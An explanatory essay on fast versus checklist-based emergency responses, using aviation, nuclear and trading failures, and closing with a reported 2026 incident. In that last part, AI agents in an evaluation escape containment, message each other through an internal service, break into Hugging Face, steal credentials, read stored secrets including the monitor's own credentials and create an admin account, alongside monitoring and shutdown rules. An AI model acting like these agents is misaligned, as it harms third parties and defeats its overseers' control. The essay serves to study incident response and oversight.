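Units of harm are hard to picture, so it may help to express the error as a delay. At 0.85 units per second, a delay of about 118 seconds does as much harm as the error. If a crew would rather make the mistake than wait two minutes, it should act from memory.

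The 17-point gap is the least reliable number in the example. It comes from operating-room crises that lasted minutes, with teams that had not drilled the steps immediately beforehand. If regular drills reduced the gap to two points, the break-even would fall to 0.1 units per second, and working from memory would be the better choice in many more emergencies. An unfamiliar presentation of the kind Casner and his colleagues used could widen the gap well beyond 17 points.

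The comparison should count only the errors that working from memory adds. A pilot who mistakes a surging engine for a burning one will go wrong from memory and will also open the wrong page, so that mistake cancels out. Most of Au's 23 checklist errors are of this kind, so it would be wrong to use his three in ten as Δp in the formula. Two of the 15 pilots noticed their mistake while reading the page, which is a small point in favor of written procedures.

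The rule also assumes that every second of delay does the same harm, but in many emergencies the harm rises sharply once a time limit passes. At 35,000 feet, only the crew working from memory had its masks on before the limit. If losing consciousness counts as 100 units of harm, reading the procedure leads to all 100, while working from memory adds at most 17, even if every slip is as bad as passing out. In such cases, the left-hand side of the rule becomes the total difference in harm between finishing later and finishing sooner. When both methods finish before the limit, that difference may be close to zero, and then even a small gain in accuracy justifies reading.

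### Mistakes that can be undone

Some mistakes only lose time. A crew that forgets the speedbrake can still extend it once somebody notices. If such a mistake costs u seconds, then L is simply c × u. The cost per second now appears on both sides and drops out:

s > Δp × u, or u < s / Δp

With the same numbers, memory wins if the mistake costs less than 20 / 0.17, or about 118 seconds, however urgent the emergency is.

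The United Airlines descent shows how close the time saved and the time lost can be. Suppose an aircraft has to lose 25,000 feet, descending at 6,000 feet per minute with the speedbrake and 4,000 without it. These rates are assumptions, not figures from the study. The descent takes 250 seconds with the speedbrake and 375 without, so a crew that never notices the omission loses 125 seconds. With a 17-point gap in omissions, working from memory loses an average of 21 seconds and saves 20. The crew would do slightly better to put on its masks from memory and read the rest, which agrees with what happened at United.

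An irreversible mistake adds harm that quick correction cannot undo. A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may be unable to restart it before the aircraft hits the ground. If the harm from the error rises from 100 to 1,000 units, the break-even rises from 0.85 to 8.5 units per second. If the harm is only ten units, as when someone puts on an oxygen mask without needing it, the break-even falls to 0.085. A pilot should therefore do some actions at once and look up others, even when they belong to the same emergency and the pilot remembers them equally well.

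As a third option, crews can do the step from memory but have a colleague confirm it first. Many airlines require this before a pilot shuts down an engine. Suppose the confirmation takes three seconds and cuts the extra risk of error from 17 points to five. The table shows the expected loss for each method, again counting an error as 100 units and leaving out the errors that happen even with the page.

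| Cost of each second | Read first | Memory, with confirmation | Memory alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 units | 4 | 5.6 | 17 |
| 1 unit | 20 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 units | 100 | 20 | 17 |

On these numbers, reading is best when each second of delay causes a loss of less than about 0.3 units, memory alone is best only above 4, and confirmation is best in between. For an irreversible error that causes a loss of 1,000 units, confirmation is best from about 3 to 40 units per second. A three-second check by a colleague is therefore worthwhile in many emergencies that seem too urgent for a handbook, provided the colleague actually looks rather than just agreeing.

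When delay and error are both very harmful, following the rule leads only to the less bad of two poor choices. If each second of delay counts as ten units of harm and an error as 1,000, reading the procedure comes to 200 units and relying on memory alone comes to 170. Supporters of automatic protection have their best case under these conditions.

### Which steps belong in memory

It makes sense to apply the rule to each step separately, because a good first step often makes delay in the later steps less harmful. After a loss of cabin pressure, for example, a second's delay matters far less once the masks are on. The time saved by memorizing the next step is then usually too little to justify the risk of misremembering it. This is a reason to keep lists of memory items short even if people could recall longer ones.

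Each extra memorised step also lowers the chance that a pilot gets the whole sequence right. If a pilot gets each step right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right is about 92 percent with four steps and 83 percent with nine. Memorising a step that could have waited therefore adds a chance of error without saving time that matters. If the pilot does the steps in a fixed order, it also delays any urgent steps after it.

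Pilots can clearly rely on memory to lower the nose after an engine failure at 500 feet. Delay is very dangerous, and a pilot who lowers the nose unnecessarily can raise it again. Setting the remaining engine to maximum continuous thrust on the Challenger also suits memory, less because it is urgent than because it is a single step that is hard to get wrong. Shutting down an engine that may be on fire is better done with confirmation or from a written checklist. Speed has some value, but the shutdown is hard to reverse and depends on knowing which engine is burning.

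A step may also be unsuitable for memory if there is a more familiar alternative. Au's pilots reached for the trim switches because pilots use those switches all the time, while they almost never touch the cutout switches that stop the runaway. Such a step may still be urgent enough to memorise, but it needs more practice than one with no familiar alternative, and some of that practice should start from signs that do not make the failure obvious.

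Because accuracy fades, whether people should do a step from memory also depends on how recently they drilled it. Suppose that working from memory adds five percentage points to the risk of error just after a drill, and two more each month. Suppose also that each second of delay does 0.6 units of harm and an error does 100. Working from memory saves 20 seconds, which prevents 12 units of harm, but its extra errors add an expected 5 + 2m units after m months. Memory is therefore the better choice for the first three and a half months. An organisation that drills this step every three months should let people do it from memory, and one that drills it once a year should print it on a card. If the step is too urgent for a card, the second organisation has to drill more often or automate it.

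## What happens when the fast response answers the wrong problem

The break-even rule doesn't account for misdiagnosis, which speed can make worse. A crew that acts after 20 seconds has had less than 20 seconds to look at its instruments, and if the action is hard to reverse, anything the crew notices later may come too late to help.

### Kegworth

On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing through 28,300 feet on its way from London to Belfast when part of a fan blade broke off in the left engine. The aircraft shook and the pilots smelt burning. They shut down the right engine, which was working normally. The left engine later lost power on the approach to East Midlands Airport, and the aircraft hit a motorway embankment near the village of Kegworth. Of the 126 people on board, 47 died.

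Trimble (1990), who led the official investigation, reconstructed the crew's actions in *Report on the accident to Boeing 737-400 G-OBME near Kegworth, Leicestershire*.

| Time after the first vibration | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 s | The captain disconnects the autopilot and flies by hand |
| 19 s | He tells the first officer to throttle the engine back |
| 43 s | He tells him to shut it down |
| 2 min 7 s | The crew cuts off the right engine's fuel |
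| 7 min 23 s | The captain starts to review what happened |
| 18 min 44 s | The left engine loses power |
| 19 min 38 s | The aircraft hits the ground |

The response failed because the crew misidentified the engine that was in trouble. The captain could not tell from the instruments which engine it was, so he asked the first officer, who answered, "It's the le... it's the right one." The right engine's readings were steady throughout, while the left engine's fluctuated except for about six seconds in the middle, when the first officer may have looked at them. He could not remember afterwards what he had seen.

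The shuddering stopped within two seconds of the crew closing the right throttle, but this was a coincidence. They had just disconnected the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, after it had slightly reduced the left engine's power. That reduction let the left engine, which was the damaged one, recover. The pilots reasonably took the calm as proof that they had found the faulty engine. Neither of them noticed that the left engine's vibration gauge stayed at its maximum for about three minutes.

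Throttling back the right engine did not doom the flight. Trimble thinks it would have been entirely appropriate as a test if the captain had gone on to reduce power on each engine in turn. At 15 seconds per engine, the test would have taken 30 seconds, less than 3 percent of the time before the left engine failed.

The crew cut off the fuel 84 seconds after the captain ordered the shutdown, because he held back the order to see whether things would settle and radio calls delayed it further. But nobody used those seconds to compare the engines, and a pause is useful only if the crew has something specific to check during it. When the captain later began to review what had happened, air traffic control interrupted him and he did not go back to it.

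Other people on board had the missing information. Three cabin attendants and many passengers had seen fire or sparks from the left engine. When the captain told the passengers that the trouble was in the right engine, some were puzzled but did not speak up. The attendants later said they had not heard him name the engine.

Boeing and the airline had both taught pilots to identify a problem before acting on it. The checklist for high engine vibration called for less thrust and stated that a shutdown was not required. But in the simulator, virtually every engine problem ended in a shutdown, and Trimble was not surprised that the pilots did what they had practised. Simulator training had taught them a consistent response, as a good drill should, but to a cue that was much too broad.

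### TransAsia flight 235

The crew of TransAsia flight 235 had less time. Fear of Landing's *Losing Two Functional Engines* (2016) recounts that their twin-propeller ATR 72-600 crashed into the Keelung River about three minutes after taking off from Taipei's Songshan Airport on 4 February 2015. Of the 58 people on board, 43 died.

During the initial climb, the right propeller feathered automatically. Feathering turns the blades edge-on to the airflow, which reduces drag after an engine failure but also removes the propeller's thrust. According to AINonline's *TransAsia Crash Report Cites Pilot Error* (2016), an intermittent fault in the automatic feathering unit may have caused this. If so, the emergency began when a device meant to protect the aircraft activated when it wasn't needed.

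The pilot flying shut down the working left engine 46 seconds later, according to AINonline's *Report Says TransAsia Pilot Shut Down Wrong Engine* (2015). FlightGlobal reports that the crew had not carried out the procedures for identifying the failure, so the mistake was again in the diagnosis. The captain discovered it eight seconds before the crash. "Wow, pulled back the wrong side throttle," he said, according to the cockpit recording quoted in the South China Morning Post.

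A pause to confirm would have done little harm here too, because the left engine was producing power until the crew shut it down. A three-second check by a colleague would have used about 7 percent of the 46 seconds. But the 30-second test that suited Kegworth would have been a poor choice, because closing the good engine's throttle so soon after take-off would have removed the only thrust. The pilots needed to compare the gauges and agree aloud on which side had lost power before either touched a lever.

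The accident is weaker evidence against trained responses than Kegworth is, because the captain may not have mastered the drill. He failed a simulator check during his promotion test in May 2014. The stated reason was "insufficient knowledge" of engine flameout. He passed a second test in June. According to AVweb's *Investigators*, an instructor noted in November that he "may need extra training" for engine failures.

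### Three Mile Island

The operators at Three Mile Island had far longer to think than either crew. Just after four in the morning on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped. The reactor shut down automatically, but the fuel still needed cooling. A relief valve opened to let off pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) found that the valve's light in the control room showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. The operators therefore believed the valve was shut while cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

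Emergency pumps started automatically and pushed in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut this to less than 100. They were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam above the water to absorb changes in pressure. If the tank fills completely, which operators call "going solid", a small change in water volume can make the pressure jump. They had learned in training to prevent this. The level was rising, so they concluded that the system held too much water. In fact, water was moving towards the open valve at the top of the tank while the system as a whole was running dry.

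Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by a campaign group, puts the loss at about 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, over a third of the cooling system's capacity and an average of 320 gallons a minute. The pumps could have replaced three times that much water at full flow, but they replaced less than a third of it at the reduced flow. The comparison is rough because the leak rate varied with the pressure. But the commission concluded that the core would not have been damaged if the operators had left the pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open.

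The operators misdiagnosed the problem here too, partly because of the misleading light and more than 100 alarms. The commission called their training greatly deficient and the written procedures confusing enough to lead them to the actions they took. Atomic Insights' *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take* argues that the operators followed their training when they cut the flow. These accounts assign blame differently, but if either is right, more drilling in the same response would only have made the operators cut the flow sooner.

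Engineers had already diagnosed the problem after an earlier incident, when they had plenty of time to think. In September 1977, the same kind of valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The water level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency water. There was no serious harm because the reactor was running at only 9 percent of its power and somebody closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, wrote a memorandum urging the company to send clear instructions to operators, but it led to no new instructions.

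The commission also found that safety analysts had concentrated on breaks in the largest pipes, which need such a fast response that designers had automated it. Analysts had paid less attention to smaller leaks, which develop more slowly and can depend on operators for a response. Roger Mattson, a senior NRC official, told the commission that analysts had thought of the operator as "a force for good", so leaving him out of their calculations seemed cautious. But this also left out the harm operators could do.

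### Procedures that start from symptoms

Lochbaum (2016) explains in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that before the Three Mile Island accident, a plant's emergency procedures required workers to identify the cause of a problem before they could choose which steps to follow. Thomas Pigford, a nuclear engineer on the President's Commission, observed in a separate statement that the procedures gave no step-by-step way to identify the problem from the information in the control room. Operators had to follow the written steps closely without guidance on which steps applied.

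The NRC responded in part by calling for new emergency procedures, and Morgenstern, Clausen and colleagues (1981) wrote *Guidelines for Preparing Emergency Procedures for Nuclear Power Plants* for the agency. In December 1982, the NRC required every plant to submit a package as part of upgrading its procedures. It began auditing the results in 1984, according to the agency's *Task HF4*.

A symptom-based procedure starts from readings that show whether the fuel is getting enough cooling, whatever the cause of the trouble. One useful quantity is how far the cooling water is from boiling:

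margin = T_boil(p) − T_water

Here T_boil(p) is the temperature at which water boils at the current pressure p. At 155 bar, roughly the normal pressure in this type of reactor, water boils at about 345°C, so water at 315°C has a margin of 30 degrees. Suppose a leak then lowers the pressure to 70 bar, where water boils at about 286°C. If the water has cooled only to 285°C, the margin is one degree, and the water around the fuel is about to turn to steam.

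A procedure might tell operators to keep the emergency pumps running until the water is again more than 25 degrees (an illustrative figure) below its boiling point. They can follow that step without knowing whether the water is escaping through a stuck valve or a broken pipe. Under such a procedure, the rising level in the pressuriser at Three Mile Island would not have been enough reason to cut the flow. Reading two gauges and looking up the boiling point would probably take less than a minute, or no time if a display does the subtraction. Somebody still has to find the leak, but can do so while the fuel is covered.

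The water level that misled the operators was also a symptom, so the reform depends on choosing the right symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical review of the new approach, concludes that the approach could in theory produce effective guidelines, but warns that different accidents may share the same symptoms when a procedure is based on only a few. If two such accidents need different treatment, operators still have to find the cause. A faulty sensor causes a similar difficulty, because the procedure is only as reliable as the readings it uses.

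### The assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX

In its safety assessment of the 737 MAX, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a particular fault and respond from memory. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor showed the wing meeting the air at too steep an angle. On two flights, a sensor gave falsely high readings and MCAS responded to a danger that did not exist. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 157.

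MCAS moved the stabiliser on the tail. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the trim switches on their control wheels, but if the sensor still showed a steep angle, MCAS would move the stabiliser again five seconds later. To stop it permanently, they had to follow the memory procedure for runaway trim and disconnect the motor with the cutout switches.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement, take "immediate action" to relieve the extra force on the controls, and follow their memory procedures. The report does not define "immediate" in seconds. FAA guidance allowed such assumptions, and Boeing used them for flight controls on all its models.

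Boeing assumed that crews would respond promptly and correctly to an unwanted MCAS activation, so it classified the event as "major", a less serious category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Because the classification determined how strict the design requirements were, Boeing could justify a design that gave crews less protection when they responded slowly.

Boeing had tested the fault with pilots in a simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it left out the faulty sensor that would have caused the movement, so the pilots did not experience the sensor's other effects. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall from the moment the aircraft began to lift off, and alerts showed that airspeed and altitude readings differed between the two sides of the cockpit. Boeing's test was closer to the standard exercise that Casner's 18 pilots all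 handled correctly than to the unfamiliar versions that gave them trouble.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Such alerts add to pilots' workload and make it harder to see which procedure should come first. Research cited by the NTSB suggests that competing alerts can also delay the response.

Three crews faced this fault, and each responded differently. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same sensor error. After several automatic trim movements, the captain used the cutout switches. He put them back to normal, saw the problem return, cut the motor out again and flew on with manual trim. The memory procedure worked for this crew, although they did not use it at the first push, when Boeing had assumed crews would.

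The crew of flight 610 used the trim switches to counter the movement more than 20 times in six minutes, but did not fully counter the last few movements. The pilots Au studied also tended to reach for these familiar switches. In terms of the four stages, the crew noticed the movement and acted against it repeatedly, but did not follow the diagnosis with the procedure that would have stopped it.

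The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches soon after the second automatic movement and apparently used them, but their response failed at the last stage. The aircraft was still trimmed nose-down when they disconnected the motor, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. The flight data suggest that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about 32 seconds before the crash. MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots briefly used the electric trim.

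The NTSB relied on preliminary accident reports and did not set out to judge the pilots. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, emphasised this when the report came out, according to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*. The evidence against assuming that pilots will respond immediately is much stronger than the evidence against either crew. The NTSB asked that manufacturers consider all the alerts that may accompany a fault, and that aircraft systems show pilots which action is most urgent. Such a display should save time in flight if it identifies the fault correctly.

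### What each remedy costs in time

Confirmation by a second person is cheap, but it requires a second opinion. At Kegworth, the captain asked the first officer for a diagnosis and acted on it, so two pilots produced only one answer. Suppose a pilot picks the wrong engine once in 20 times, and a colleague who checks independently is also wrong once in 20. Both will pick the wrong engine once in 400 times. If the colleague simply agrees on half of the occasions, the rate becomes

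0.05 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.026

or about once in 38. The independent check is some ten times as effective for the same few seconds. One way to encourage it is for the colleague to read the gauges before hearing the first pilot's answer.

Another remedy is to begin with an action that is safe under every likely diagnosis, so that the crew can act at once and diagnose afterwards. The F-15 pilots' rule for an engine failure on take-off is to climb first and investigate later, which would also have suited the TransAsia crew. At Kegworth, slightly reducing power on both engines would probably have steadied the damaged one without the crew needing to know which it was, and they could have restored power in seconds.

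The best first action need not be harmless. At Three Mile Island, keeping the pumps on carried some risk if the system really was full. Suppose that high pressure in a full system would have done ten units of harm, while cutting the flow during a leak would have done 1,000. If p is the probability of a leak, keeping the pumps on is the better choice when

1,000 × p > 10 × (1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above about 1 percent. On these illustrative numbers, the operators would have had to be about 99 percent sure that there was no leak before cutting the flow. A rising water level could not justify that much confidence while the pressure was falling.

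The table compares the time each remedy takes. The figures are rough assumptions.

| Remedy | Delay before the first action | Possible delay later |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom-based steps | Up to a minute to read the gauges and find the step | The fault continues until somebody finds the cause |
| Confirmation by a colleague | 3 seconds for a look at the gauges, or 30 for a test of each engine | More discussion if the two disagree |
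| First action safe under every likely diagnosis | None for diagnosis | The specific cure waits, so a burning engine burns for longer |

A crew can combine these remedies by starting with the safe action and asking for confirmation only before a step that is hard to undo. At Kegworth, this would have delayed the shutdown by perhaps 30 seconds without delaying the first response.

Some emergencies have no safe first action. The 737 MAX crews had a stall warning, which normally calls for lowering the nose, while MCAS was pushing the nose towards the ground. Holding a pitch and thrust known to keep the aircraft flying could have given them time, but they would still have had to deal with the stabiliser. If the controls seem to jam just after the decision speed on take-off, the captain has even less leeway, because neither stopping nor continuing is reliably safe and there is no time to ask a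 colleague.

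## What carries over to people who shut down automated systems

When an automated system goes wrong, somebody usually has to decide whether to stop it. In companies that run large computer systems, that person is often the *on-call engineer*, who takes turns with colleagues to answer alarms at any hour. Like a pilot, the engineer has to notice, diagnose, decide and act. The engineer can open a written procedure more easily than a pilot can, because the engineer is already at a screen. But a faulty program can keep doing damage thousands of times a minute while the engineer reads.

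### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems bought and sold huge numbers of shares that no customer had asked for, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to a technician who had copied new software to only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges. The eighth still ran old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. This code no longer kept count of the shares it had already traded, so it kept placing orders, turning 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

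Knight's response first failed before the market opened, when staff missed early signs of the fault. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 emails that named the order system and contained an error message about the old code. Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff generally did not read them. Trading began at 9:30, so the firm had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost any money.

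Once the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, but they could not quickly tell where it came from because the account collected trades from several sources. Their monitoring screen did not display the account's $2 million limit or sound an alarm when the account passed it, and the screen fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight's technology team then looked for the fault while the system went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. The old code was still on those servers, so new orders began triggering it there as well. Undoing the latest change is a common and often good first move in computing. The SEC does not explain why the team tried it, but if they did it out of habit, they responded quickly to the wrong problem, as the pilots did at Kegworth when they shut down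 the right-hand engine.

On average, Knight lost about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. The average is rough because the final loss depended on the prices at which the firm got rid of the shares. At that rate, taking 20 seconds to open and read a page would have cost $3.4 million. If the page had told staff to disconnect the system from the market, and they had done so after five minutes, they would have avoided roughly $400 million of the loss.

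Disconnecting would have been a good first action because it required no diagnosis. But customers' orders would have gone unfilled or had to take another route, and staff may hesitate to cause that without permission. The SEC concluded that Knight had no adequate incident response procedures and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight did have an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one trading group when their losses passed a limit, but not for the system that failed. The firm settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, which were not tested in court.

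### Google's claim for playbooks

Engineers call a written procedure for a failure in a computer system a *playbook*. The best-known estimate of how much playbooks help comes from Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded the team that keeps Google's services running. In his introduction to the company's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), he claims that thinking through a response in advance and writing it down improves the mean time to repair (the average time from a failure to a working system) about threefold compared with "winging it".

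Sloss offers no data for the threefold gain. He does not say how many failures Google compared, whether engineers with playbooks faced the same kinds of failure as those without, or how much the results varied. He also compares an engineer who improvises with one who has both a playbook and practice, so the gain may come partly from the practice. Google drills its engineers in an exercise called the Wheel of Misfortune, in which someone talks through a simulated failure in front of colleagues, much like the US Air Force's morning stand-up.

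The claim is plausible as one company's experience, and the hospital trials give it some support, although they mainly measured missed steps. If the claim had held at Knight, the incident would have lasted 15 minutes instead of 45, and the firm would have lost about $300 million less. But nobody at Knight had foreseen this fault, so no playbook for it could have existed. A useful playbook page would have had to start from a symptom, for example with an instruction to disconnect the system whenever it sent out far more orders than it received. The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders going out with those coming in.

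### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing how well its AI agents could attack software. An *AI agent* is a program in which an AI model works through a task by itself, running commands and using tools. The agents were supposed to stay inside a closed test environment, but some got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August that lets readers follow the response almost step by step.

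| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the June alert |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent exchanging messages with others and going online against the rules | – |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue | 0 |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, and they shut it down | 8 |
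| 7 July | The cybersecurity tests resume | 10 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 14–16 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that somebody has attacked it | 19 |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | 22 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents carried out the attack | 23 |

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that it was also the source of the attack. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, identifies the week OpenAI spent unaware of this as one of the main findings, and criticises monitoring that never alerted the researchers running the tests to what their agents were doing.

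The companies made the connection by comparing their findings. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation and had also found the address of an OpenAI server.

Stopping everything took longer. OpenAI blocked new runs of the test by 20 July, and by 23 July it had reports that all work with that family of models had shut down. On 29 July it found one more version still running. The responders first had to find every copy of what they wanted to stop, whereas a pilot who closes a throttle knows at once whether the engine has lost power.

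### Speed, recognition or authority

On 27 June the tool raised an alert and responders investigated, so slowness was not why the response failed. They got the facts largely right, tracing the activity to agents in a hacking test that were using an internal service as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff then advised that nobody needed to stop the test.

They had seen what was happening but had not understood what it meant. OpenAI does not say why. One likely difficulty is that these agents were supposed to attack software, so signs that would alarm a security team elsewhere may have looked like the test working as intended. An engineer in that position needs to know which actions fall outside the test, just as a pilot needs to know which vibration calls for a shutdown.

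The information also failed to reach the people who could have used it, as at Kegworth, where cabin attendants saw which engine was on fire but the pilots were not told. OpenAI says that the leaders of the 5 July response did not know about the message board or grasp its importance, though an internal team had seen agents using it in May and on-call staff had described it in June. Unaware of the wider problem, the leaders treated the July outage as a security flaw to repair. The tests restarted two days later, and within a day agents were back on the internet.

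It is harder to judge who had the authority to stop the test. The on-call staff gave advice about stopping it, but OpenAI does not say whether they could have done so themselves or who could have overruled them. OpenAI plans to set out who may pause or end a run, which suggests that this was unclear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the episode as a failure both to see the warnings and to act on them. OpenAI's own accounts are not quite consistent. Its technical report concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should have".

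Speed did matter on 19 July. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. At 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48, an agent created an administrator account for itself, which responders deleted about eight hours later. The attack on Hugging Face was already over, so faster action that afternoon would have protected only OpenAI's own systems.

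Of the three explanations, recognition has the most evidence. Staff had two weeks to act after the June alert, and the right decision would have prevented the intrusion even if it had taken a whole day to reach. The evidence comes from OpenAI, the company that made the mistakes. Outside advisers checked its main findings, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signals.

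### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI responded with a rule for staff who are unsure whether an alert is real. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system that now examines agents' actions and, where it can, their written reasoning. If it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. OpenAI aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting the behaviour, so up to an hour may pass before the activity stops.

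In June the staff looked for a reason to stop the test and did not find one. Under the new rule, they would need a reason to let it continue, and would pause it if they were unsure.

This is sensible when a pause is cheap. Suppose that pausing a test needlessly wastes one day, and that failing to pause a dangerous one costs 14 days, since OpenAI later halted part of its training for two weeks. If p is the probability that the alert is genuine, pausing is the better choice when

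14 × p > 1 × (1 − p)

or whenever p is above 1/15, which is about 7 percent. The one-day figure is an assumption, and the calculation counts only OpenAI's own lost time. If it included the harm to Hugging Face, an even smaller probability would justify a pause.

Airline crews make a similar decision in advance when they set the decision speed for a rejected take-off. But they calculate that speed before each flight, whereas OpenAI has not published a calculation behind its 30 minutes. Pilots can also read their speed off a dial, while OpenAI's staff must judge whether an alert is "conclusively" false, and tired staff who have seen several harmless alerts may decide too easily that it is. In the cockpit the captain has the final say, but under OpenAI's rule three teams are paged, and they will need to know whose doubt is enough to stop the run.

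Nuclear engineers also use a figure of 30 minutes, but their convention leaves the first half hour to machines, while OpenAI's rule gives it to people. On 11 July, the agents were sharing Hugging Face's internal credentials with one another 29 minutes after uploading a malicious file to the site. If people had received an alert at the moment of the upload and then discussed it for half an hour, they would have acted too late to prevent this.

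The rule is more useful when the alert comes early. On 19 July, a pause 30 minutes after the alert would have begun at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. Even if the alert had taken another half hour to reach staff, the pause would have begun an hour and 40 minutes before the secrets were read. What would have happened on 27 June is less certain, because that alert came from a conventional security tool and the rule covers only the most severe alerts from the new monitoring system.

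OpenAI says the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That would have been early enough, but the claim needs some caution because OpenAI used hindsight from the incident to make its monitors better at catching this kind of behaviour. Testing a monitor on the case that shaped it is a little like testing pilots on the exercise they have just practised. A page would also not have been enough without the rule, since the June alert reached staff too.

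False alarms will determine how long people keep following the rule. F-16 pilots ignored or switched off ground warnings that came too early, and engineers may do the same with a pager. OpenAI has not published a false-alarm rate, but it does report that the monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the monitored work uses to run its models.

OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers a page within a short time. For severe cases, it eventually wants a shutdown that needs no human decision. Supporters of automatic protection would say that OpenAI should have started with automatic shutdown, at least for tests it can restart the next morning.

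### Federal practices and shutdown bills

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued joint guidance called *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. Its title reflects an executive order that tells agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document contains ten voluntary practices.

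Under the shutdown provisions described in the National Law Review, organisations should prepare for incidents by building ways to quickly block, contain or end an agent's activity, holding drills, and scoring incidents by severity. During an incident, they should shut down the affected runs automatically and pause similar agents. Before restarting, they should check that the shutdown mechanisms work and that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it.

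The replay is a good test of a repair, but it tests only the route used in the original incident. After the July outage OpenAI blocked the route the agents had used, and a replay might well have shown that the repair worked, but the agents then found a different route. Varying the replay, as the Dutch researchers varied their engine failures, would be a harder test of the same controls.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the practices also call for shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or somebody tampers with it. A reactor's control rods work on the same principle, dropping if the magnets that hold them lose power. The provision matters for agents that can reach their own monitors. At OpenAI, agents had obtained credentials for the security tool within three hours of its alert.

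The agencies also define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight of it or the operator's limits on its task. A near miss is an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. With these definitions, the on-call staff on 27 June would have had good grounds for calling the event at least a near miss, but they would still have needed to know whether a near miss meant stopping the test.

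In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. They recommended that developers set clear escalation rules and hold regular exercises. OpenAI's on-call staff made their decision 11 months later, and after the attack the company was still developing a framework of severity levels to trigger escalation. Its 30-minute rule sets a threshold only for its own most severe alerts. The federal practices could encourage other companies to write their own rules, but do not require it.

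MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident response, though there is no timetable. The plan follows a workshop with more than 400 participants, some of whom warned that AI agents may fail faster than people can react. Others discussed how hard it is to contain an agent that can use many connected services, since isolating one computer may achieve little, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

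Legislators have proposed requiring a means of shutting down AI systems. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down fully and to describe in advance when they would do so, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. In August 2026, members of Congress were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report on the website of the Office of Rep. Lieu.

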